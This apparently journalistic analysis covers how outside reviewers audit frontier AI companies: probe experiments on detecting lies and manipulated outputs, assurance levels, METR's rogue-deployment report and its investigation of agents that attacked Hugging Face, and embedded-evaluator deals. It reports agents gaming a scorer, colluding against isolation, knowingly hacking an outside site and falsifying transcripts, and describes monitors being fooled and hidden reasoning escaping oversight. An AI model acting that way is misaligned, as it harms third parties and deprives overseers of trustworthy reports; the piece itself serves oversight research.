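Goyal and colleagues rewarded a large gap in some classifiers during training and penalised it in others, which gave them a wide range of gaps to test. The probe estimated the gap in classifiers it had not been trained on, using 4 to 100 queries per estimate.

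Access to the classifiers' internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. The small benefit from internal access is unsurprising because a fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. A company that refuses access to internals could reasonably offer this auditor more queries instead.

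In the manipulation audit, the auditor asks how the model classifies an input, and the developer sometimes deceives the auditor by returning the model's response to a different input, chosen because it gives the opposite answer and still looks plausible. Goyal and colleagues built 1,500 small classifiers for this audit. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

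An auditor that saw only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Seeing the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average. Seeing the hidden layer closest to the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input 0.05. For auditors with more than the yes-or-no answers, more queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and a larger probe rarely made a difference.

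With those gains, the average is about 0.69. That average includes the smallest probes and the fewest queries, but it's still far from reliable detection. The result matters most to a reviewer who doesn't trust the company, because a developer can easily change one answer but would find it harder to fake several layers of activations that lead to it.

For the lie-detection audit, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection. Each model was asked whether a statement was true, sometimes with an instruction to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise answer correctly.

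The probe began with only the text of the query and reply. It then received a summary of the probabilities the model had given to its words, and after that the hidden layers, starting near the output. Nearly all the benefit came from the first hidden layer added, which raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised AUROC by at most 0.035.

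| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The figure of 0.73 follows from Goyal and colleagues' estimate that the extra transcripts added about 0.17. The extra transcripts made up for most of the missing access but not all of it, since an auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer did slightly better than one with thirty times as many transcripts and no access to hidden layers.

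The averages hide large differences between models. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's. A rule based on Google's model might deny reviewers access they would badly need for Mistral's.

Probes also did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. In one new kind, a model gave one answer in neutral conditions and a different one under pressure about possible harm. On these lies, the probes for Meta's and Mistral's models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More access sometimes lowered the scores, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to their training examples.

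This last result is the most worrying for frontier models, because the lies an overseer cares about most are ones that nobody has collected examples of. A reviewer could train an excellent detector on lies that a model told under instruction and still miss deception that arose in some other way. Goyal and colleagues also caution that their three tasks don't represent all audits, and their best results may overstate how well an auditor would do, because their main charts show the highest of the 64 scores for each combination.

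A company could provide the access that mattered most for detecting lies without revealing much of its architecture. Goyal and colleagues identify layers by their relative depth, such as 97% of the way to the output. A company could label activations the same way without disclosing how many layers the model has.

### Whether training rewarded bad conduct

A reviewer can't tell from a model's architecture what the developer rewarded, so they need outside-the-box access. The most useful records are samples of the training tasks, the rules or models that scored the answers, and logs of how the scores changed during training.

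These records could explain faults that a reviewer can observe but not account for. If a model's chain of thought has become suspiciously tidy, for example, the records are the most direct way to tell whether the developer rewarded tidiness in the chain of thought itself or only in final answers. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that this kind of access lets auditors trace a problem to a dataset or a developer's decision, and judge whether the proposed fix addresses the cause.

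Samples of training data also have limits, because frontier models train on far more material than a reviewer can read, and a company that selects the samples can leave out embarrassing ones. Reviewers should therefore choose their own samples where they can, and check that the records list any other models that supplied training data.

### Whether the company keeps its own rules

Companies publish policies on when they will test a model, who must approve its release and what would make them stop. Checking whether they follow those policies is closer to ordinary auditing than to computer science. A reviewer compares what the policy requires with approval emails, test logs and incident reports, and asks staff what happened.

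An audit can be right about everything it examined and still give the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. The reviewer may examine the company's safest product while the company uses a riskier model internally. The company may change a filter or give the model a new tool after the review, and the findings no longer apply. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For example, a model may refuse harmful requests in a chat but carry out the same work in pieces as an agent. A company may also protect its public service but guard the model's weights poorly.

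To catch these errors, the reviewer needs a list of the company's models and some way to check that the list is complete. Records of chip use can help, because a large training run takes a great deal of computing power. If the company's known projects don't account for all the chips it used, the reviewer has a reason to ask what the rest were used for.

Documents and interviews cannot replace access to the model. Goyal and colleagues point out that during the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, METR's researchers worked in OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved.

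Architecture matters to this kind of review only when the company has made a rule about it. If the company promised to limit looping, or to explain any design change that made its models harder to monitor, the reviewer must see the design to check the promise.

### How much confidence each level of access supports

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Audits at higher levels take longer, require more access and rely less on what the company says.

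| Level | Typical access | What the audit can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off; chain of thought; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed training runs |
| 2, moderate | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; computing records; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
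| 3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or person | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers; several audit teams; surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

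A Level 1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that it would cost $300,000 to $600,000. They put Level 2 at $1 million or more for several months' work. A lead auditor stays for years at Level 3, and checking is continuous at Level 4, so either could cost several million dollars a year. Cost is unlikely to be the main objection for a company that spends billions on chips.

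They recommend Level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they counted one of METR's earlier reviews of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first Level 1 audits. They expected Level 2 to become practical in the first half of 2026, given enough investment in standard methods and in protecting companies' secrets. They think Level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and Level 4 by late 2027, but consider both dates uncertain.

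Reviewers received much less than this when Brundage and colleagues wrote. Evaluators "rarely — if ever" had access to training data, chain of thought, model internals or even basic documentation about training and deployment. The exceptions were mostly short pilots with government institutes and a few non-profits. Developers acknowledged that their own confidence in their safeguards relied on such information. Evaluations seldom lasted more than a few weeks and often only days, and companies sometimes limited how fast evaluators could send queries. The embedded reviews that began in the autumn of 2026 have improved on these conditions in several respects.

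Architecture does not fit neatly into the four levels. Brundage and colleagues define it as part of white-box access, so a reviewer would have a clear claim to it only at Level 3, alongside the weights of every model the company has. Yet a reviewer can read a design document without access to any weights. Brundage and colleagues partly recognise this by including "architectural details" and architecture documents in a longer list of useful evidence, without assigning them to a level.

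There is a good case for moving architecture down to Level 2. A reviewer at that level already interviews staff and reads confidential safety documents, and an engineer could explain in an afternoon how many layers a model has, how often they repeat and what passes between them. Checking the explanation against the code would take longer, but far less time than a multi-year engagement. The company's fear of leaks is a reason to restrict who attends the interview, but requiring the reviewer to examine every other model first would not lessen that fear.

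Brundage and colleagues also say that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may when a client withholds records. Under this rule, a reviewer who couldn't see a model's architecture would decline to endorse any safety claim that depended on it. The company would probably reply that protecting a trade secret is adequate justification, so someone else would have to decide whether it is.

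### The missing evidence on design documents

None of the experiments described here measured how much a design document helps a reviewer. The auditing game combined weights with training data. Goyal and colleagues varied activations, queries and computing power, and left documentation to future work. All their small classifiers had the same arrangement of layers, so describing it couldn't have helped the auditor tell them apart. The four language models were open, so the researchers could look up their designs.

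The case for showing reviewers an architecture therefore rests on reasoning. The reasoning is strong for opaque serial depth, which follows from the design and can't be established by questioning the model. A reviewer could work it out from the weights and the code that runs them, but not from the activations of a few layers. Design documents could plausibly help with hidden objectives and lies too, but nobody in these studies tested this.

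Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether auditors need a model's design documents to find misbehaviour. They could train a set of small language models, some with loops or hidden channels between tokens and some without, and plant misbehaviour in a few of each kind. Two groups of auditors would get the same queries, activations and time, but only one group would get the design documents. If both groups found the misbehaviour equally well, companies would have a better argument for withholding architecture from reviewers who are looking for that kind of misbehaviour. They would still have to disclose it to anyone checking how much reasoning the model can do that doesn't appear in its written output.

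### The minimum for each type of claim

The experiments support the entries below on fairness, manipulation, lies and hidden objectives. The other entries, and most of the judgments about architecture, rest on the arguments above. Every review also needs enough time and some assurance that the reviewer is examining the same system the company uses.

| Claim to test | Minimum information | Is architecture needed? |
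|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous ability | Queries to a version without safeguards | Irrelevant |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | The same, plus fine-tuning and the highest computing settings in use | Helpful if the number of loops can vary |
| The model treats two groups alike | Many queries and enough computing power to analyse them | Irrelevant |
| The company is reporting the model's real responses | Raw output scores and activations from several layers | Helpful |
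| A particular reply is not a lie | Labelled examples and activations from at least one layer | Helpful |
| The model has no hidden objective | Training data samples, fine-tuning and access to internals | Helpful |
| Long reasoning has to pass through readable text | The number of layers and loops, everything that passes between steps, and code to confirm them | Necessary |
| Training did not reward bad conduct | Training tasks, scoring rules, logs and the names of any models that supplied data | Irrelevant |
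| The company keeps its own rules | Decision records, staff interviews, test logs, a full list of models and computing records | Necessary only for rules about architecture |

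## What AI companies have shown outside reviewers so far

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only once it was finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says they usually test the final checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, shortly before public release. Apollo, which hopes to do embedded work itself, argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models, which evaluators can't learn from a finished model.

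During 2026, several companies let reviewers see much more than this. They shared the least about architecture, where their clearest disclosure was an answer to a questionnaire.

### The questionnaire behind the Frontier Risk Report

In its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also gave it private information about how they used and monitored agents and what had gone wrong.

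METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from a company actively investigating, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR's judgment that monitoring the chain of thought was likely to work depends partly on the models' architecture. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the project for METR, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR asked the four companies whether their models had architectures that let them think in neuralese instead of English, and all four said they did not. METR made the judgment because, according to its Progress Report, the most capable model at each company could not carry out long chains of serial reasoning without its chain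 of thought.

METR checked the companies' questionnaire answers about model design indirectly, by testing models on four benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. A model with a powerful hidden channel for reasoning might have done suspiciously well. The check isn't conclusive, since a model could do badly on purpose.

A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving model trying to get past the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. He disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR noted that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also had access to his notes and brainstorming, and concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

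This finding also depends on the answer about architecture. The researcher succeeded, but he could plan in his head, and METR thought the models could not. If a company adopted a design that let a model plan at length without writing anything down, the model would be in much the same position as the researcher.

According to Cotra, METR had to decide what argument it wanted to make about risk before it wrote its questionnaire, and every question needed an obvious connection to that argument. It could ask about neuralese because researchers had already identified it as a danger, but it could not ask a company to "describe your training process in detail", which might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking the owners if they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

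METR's contacts at each company passed the answers up the chain, lawyers and communications staff reviewed them, and METR received what Cotra calls a "Very Official Response". The companies could redact anything they had shared. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When METR could finally talk to more people, those people raised a whole set of new considerations. The researcher inside Anthropic could not tell his manager how the exercise was going.

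Cotra would like outside scientists to see nearly everything a company's own researchers can see, including architecture designs, as the AI Futures Project has proposed. She admits that this would eliminate nearly all of the companies' valuable intellectual property and much of America's lead over China. She expects the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on third-party auditing, which METR does.

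The answers about neuralese also went out of date quickly, because they covered the models each company had when it replied. A company could answer truthfully in March and start training a different design in April, so The Information's September report that Astra used recurrent depth does not show that OpenAI gave METR a false answer.

The question was also too general to settle the dispute about Astra. The term "neuralese" fits a model that reasons for a thousand steps in internal numbers, but an engineer could honestly deny that it fits a model that runs a few layers twice. To learn about such a small change, METR would have had to ask how many layers the model had and how often they repeated, and then ask again about the next model.

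### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. According to Goyal and colleagues, the breach triggered no mandatory reporting requirement, but OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July. METR sent Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, and hired Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to join them. They worked at OpenAI for six days and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

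OpenAI had planned for the investigators to visit for two days. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could easily miss agents that had taken part in other ways. In their private drafts, the investigators pointed out the gaps in this evidence, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. On the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the shared message board. The investigators already had some of these, and ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, all with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

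The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they used a sample to check how complete their data was. They picked 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small pieces missing. Other reviewers could use this method wherever a company holds two sets of records that should match.

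OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and was any of them meant for release?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last of the seven questions. The other six resembled questions that METR had proposed in July for investigations of this kind, but the agreement omitted some of the hardest questions from that proposal. The investigators were not to examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem.

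The investigation also covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The Decoder reported that METR had acknowledged in its proposal that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI called the "highly-persistent internal model" and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The investigators could not query the research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented outsiders from rerunning the model under different conditions to see how far it would go.

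#### What the investigators found

Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the way the instructions required. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs have this flaw, which was unintentional. The agents looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and began to divide up the work. Some took risks to get information for the others, even though this was likely to make them fail their own tasks.

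About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because it might help the group. They also assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had reached the answer, so much of their effort went into defeating a check that OpenAI had not set up.

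At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% made a transcript show an action they had not taken in place of the one they had. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

The agents did not seem inclined to falsify their chains of thought, and METR isn't sure why. If they had, or if the model had been able to reason at length without writing, the investigators would have found it much harder to establish a motive. The messages on the board would still have shown what the agents told each other, but not always why each one joined in.

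#### How far to trust the findings

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, many of which ran to millions of tokens. METR takes no payment for this work, but accepted free credits from OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth, mostly to have agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read the material. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which could make the attackers look less deceptive than they were.

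GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident it would have noticed a lie. I would trust the broad findings more than any single anecdote the investigators could not check by hand, because the broad findings rest on many consistent messages.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. The private version of METR's report contained more than 100 raw passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how the research model was trained and used, citing intellectual property. METR said that, apart from what it had marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

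METR said that while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, it had in mind that it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It said this affected some of its judgment calls, but it stood by its conclusions.

None of the seven questions concerned the research model's architecture. The Wall Street Journal reports that the inquiry's scope had caused friction within OpenAI. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to be sure that outsiders would not see the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had assigned to work with METR, worried that METR would get too little access. The inquiry worked well enough without the architecture because it was about what the agents had done. An inquiry into why they did it would need the training records first and might also need the architecture.

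### What Anthropic gave METR

Amodei and Altman made their pledges on 12 September, about two weeks after METR's report. Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, and Anthropic used the same phrase when it announced its agreement with METR on 15 October.

Anthropic presented the agreement as a substitute for publishing everything. It said some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore see this material in private and publish their evidence and conclusions. The aim was for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does.

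METR has better terms than Anthropic's other reviewers. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access. At the lowest level, groups such as SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Reviewers at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. Only METR is at the top level so far.

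For most subjects, this is a big improvement on the questionnaire. METR went from one researcher for three weeks to a team of six, and it can ask Anthropic's staff follow-up questions without first justifying each one to four sets of lawyers. If an answer seems evasive, METR can often check it by looking at the internal tools.

The main exception is architecture, which Anthropic usually withholds. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions that cover certain architecture details. So even if Anthropic showed METR a design, it could keep those details out of METR's report. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed something and say whether METR thought the removal was justified.

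By default, METR's six researchers can check Anthropic's architecture no better than METR could in the spring, when it had to take the company's word. This especially weakens a review of monitoring. METR can watch the monitors at work, read the incident reports and try to fool the software, but it may still not know how much reasoning the next Claude model could do without leaving anything for the monitors to read.

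The first big study from METR's deeper access appeared on 5 November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, which is much broader than the categories reported in October, though the study may have had separate terms. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what was left out.

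### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI took longer. In October it said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside the company. The Wall Street Journal reports that METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

ITPro quotes a general list of what these reviewers may receive, including source code, checkpoints, OpenAI's training and test data, its monitoring tools and technical documents, and conversations with the staff who did the work. Each reviewer gets "some of" these, depending on what its evaluation needs.

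| Reviewer | Task | Access announced |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records from that run |
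| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Study models' internals to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

The specific lists that thezvi quotes at length for Apollo, METR and Transluce don't include source code, though Apollo's and METR's include checkpoints. The lists may be incomplete, but an engagement can satisfy the general list without any of these three seeing the code that defines a model's design.

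A reviewer who could open a checkpoint file would see the number and shapes of its sets of weights, which is most of what they would need to count the layers, but one who could only query the model through an interface would learn almost nothing about its design. Goodfire's staff probably have the best view of the architecture, since it is hard to study a model's internal states without learning how they connect. But OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's findings, and Goodfire's role is largely to help them debug models.

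OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is the most directly relevant to hidden reasoning. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' control, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

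That final question is partly about architecture. Apollo can test whether monitors catch bad behaviour in the models OpenAI shows it, but to say that a long plan would have to appear in readable text, it needs to know how many layers and loops the model has. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of "technical infeasibility" or "security risks", as well as to protect intellectual property. Apollo's best protection is its right to publish a list of the questions it could not assess. If hidden reasoning is on that list, readers will know to treat the rest of its verdict on detectability with caution.

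Few people outside OpenAI think these terms match Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Boise State Public Radio reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four could use OpenAI's internal Slack. thezvi adds that none of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

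In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, ideally with the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

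OpenAI replies that no standard for embedded assessment exists yet. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, says that reviewers are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Her claim is fair if the comparison is with a few days' testing of a finished model. Apollo will see checkpoints from different stages of training, and METR will see records from a run that its staff could otherwise only have read about. But Altman promised the access an employee has, and employees, unlike these reviewers, do not usually have to ask the company which colleagues they may talk to.

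Transluce's staff will have six weeks of access from early December, after OpenAI has approved each of them. OpenAI pays for the computing power but does not pay Transluce. The staff can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They can appeal its decisions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive their full, unredacted report.

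Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This puts useful pressure on OpenAI, because a refusal to explain a model's design would become public. But Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and it cannot publish results about such models. A company is likely to try a new architecture in an internal model first, so the public could miss the earliest warning. The committee would get that warning and have to decide how to respond.

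Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. None of the four reviewers had findings to report when OpenAI announced the agreements, so it is too early to tell how often OpenAI will say no.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Reviewers depend heavily on employees who are willing to talk to them. The Wall Street Journal reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dismissals made it harder for reviewers to count on that willingness.

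Korbak, Balesni and Wang had all worked on keeping models' reasoning readable. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, which Wang co-wrote. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

The dispute began over model architecture. Over the summer Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies should avoid designs that let models reason for longer without writing their steps down. Balesni posted it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included Jakub Pachocki, and by August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he sent theirs to Greenblatt with the company's secrets removed, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. On 1 September The Information published its story about Astra. OpenAI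 began looking for the source, and Balesni says its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

OpenAI's security staff asked to see the researchers' phones and found that some of the researchers had messaged Greenblatt on Signal using disappearing messages. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

OpenAI says the employees it dismissed broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It says it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. OpenAI had not approved their use of Signal, but it says this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

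The researchers say that OpenAI's stated reasons were pretexts. Balesni says that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had said or done wrong. Both say that they never shared the company's secrets. Wang says that OpenAI dismissed her over her access to an executive's email. She says that she had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

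Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. The researchers say they received no written explanation, and OpenAI has not said publicly what information they allegedly mishandled. thezvi acknowledges that employers often have legal reasons to keep such details private, but he finds the researchers more believable because of how OpenAI has treated critics before. If The Information described its source accurately, OpenAI did have a real leak to investigate, but that doesn't show whether these three researchers were involved.

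The effect on other staff doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand, and he has a stake in the dispute. But employees who see the main contact for an outside investigation lose his job, without a public explanation of what he did, have good reason to say less to the next investigator, especially about architecture, since that was the subject of the leak.

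In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three asked the company to keep its promise on embedded reviewers, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI shared a memo in which one of its research leaders "strongly agreed" with their recommendations.

The protocols OpenAI announced in November include rules on conversations with employees. Under Apollo's agreement, its staff cannot publish something they learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the next model will loop its layers far more often. Before publishing this, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it or find it in the records Apollo is allowed to see. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how that limited its conclusions, but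 it could not repeat what the engineer had said.

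## Checking claims about an architecture without revealing it

A reviewer may ask how many times a model repeats its layers for safety reasons, but a rival company would pay a great deal for the same answer. Redacting the reviewer's report keeps the secret from the public but not from the reviewer. A company can use several methods to convince outsiders that one statement about a design is true while revealing little else. These methods differ greatly in cost, and nearly all of them can miss a model that the reviewer doesn't know exists.

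### What a leaked design is worth

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model as soon as they have enough chips and train away its safeguards. They also learn most of the architecture, because running the model requires knowing how the weights fit together. But the stolen model soon falls behind newer ones. A rival who steals a design must spend months and a lot of money training a model that uses it before it is of any use, but the design can then improve every model the rival trains.

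The post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a rough estimate of how many parameters looping could save. In one experiment, running the same block of layers twice made a model perform like one with 1.38 times as many parameters. At that rate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would match an ordinary one with 10 trillion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra gains as much.

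Academics have studied looping since 2023, so the idea itself was not secret. Their results were mixed. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops in training, while the much larger Loopie uses only two. An AI model wrote the post's summary of these papers, and the post's author had not read most of them. Rivals learned from The Information's report that OpenAI had apparently found looping worthwhile in a flagship model. Knowing the number of loops and their position in the network would help rivals more, because they could skip many failed experiments.

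The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know the secret. If each of n people has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance of a leak is about 6% for six people and 63% for a hundred. But the company's own employees also add to the risk. If 200 of them already know the design, the chance is 87%, and adding six reviewers raises it by less than one percentage point. These numbers are illustrative, and a company could fairly object that a reviewer who also works for its rivals is riskier than an average employee.

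Both insiders and outside connections have caused security problems at AI companies. thezvi reports in *AI #190* that OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical bug, and in *AI #192* that red teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, got into Anthropic's Slack by exploiting third-party vulnerabilities.

### What Redwood asked companies to disclose

Nine days after the report on Astra, Redwood Research published *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), a plan for disclosing the safety-relevant facts about a design without publishing the design. Redwood mainly asks for regular, independently verified reports on the opaque serial depth of a company's "near-frontier" models, which are general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. It includes research prototypes that no customer uses in this group,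 partly because a company can abandon a bad design more easily early on.

Redwood also wants companies to share their evidence on how architecture and training affect monitorability, with outside experts reviewing the unredacted results every six months or so. Each company would publish a policy explaining which designs it considers risky, what tests would show such a design to be acceptable, and how it would trade performance against monitorability. It would also disclose roughly how much it invests in those designs, for example as a share of its research computing power. Redwood accepts that companies would give up some intellectual property, but thinks the public interest justifies it.

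### Attestation

The easiest method is for a company to put a precise statement in writing and accept responsibility if it is false. Jakub Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's was similar, though it was not a formal attestation.

Outsiders had to trust that Pachocki knew the facts and was using words in their ordinary sense. Even an honest answer can mislead. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" for its depth that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. Some looped models have such a dial. Huginn, for example, could use 64 loops effectively, twice the average number used in its training.

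An attestation should therefore give both the depth a model currently uses and the greatest depth at which it works well, including after a little extra training. It also needs a date, and the company should have a duty to correct it, since its next model may have a different design.

Even a carefully limited statement reveals some information about the architecture. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* uses Pachocki's ratio to guess that Astra uses three or four loops. A rival could make the same guess, though it may be wrong.

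Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, both still at OpenAI at the time, soon made statements similar to Pachocki's. Both had campaigned for readable reasoning, so their support was probably more convincing than another executive's would have been. Reviewers could systematically seek support from such employees.

### Interviews and a channel for employees

Redwood Research suggests that reviewers could verify a company's depth figures without seeing any architecture, by interviewing employees and giving staff a way to report false answers. It says this "could be sufficient" but does not describe a procedure.

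The company could send the exact claim to everyone who trains or runs its models. The reviewer would then choose engineers from different teams, interview them separately, and ask each whether any model exceeds the stated depth. The engineers could answer without explaining the design. Anyone who knew the claim was false could contact the reviewer in confidence.

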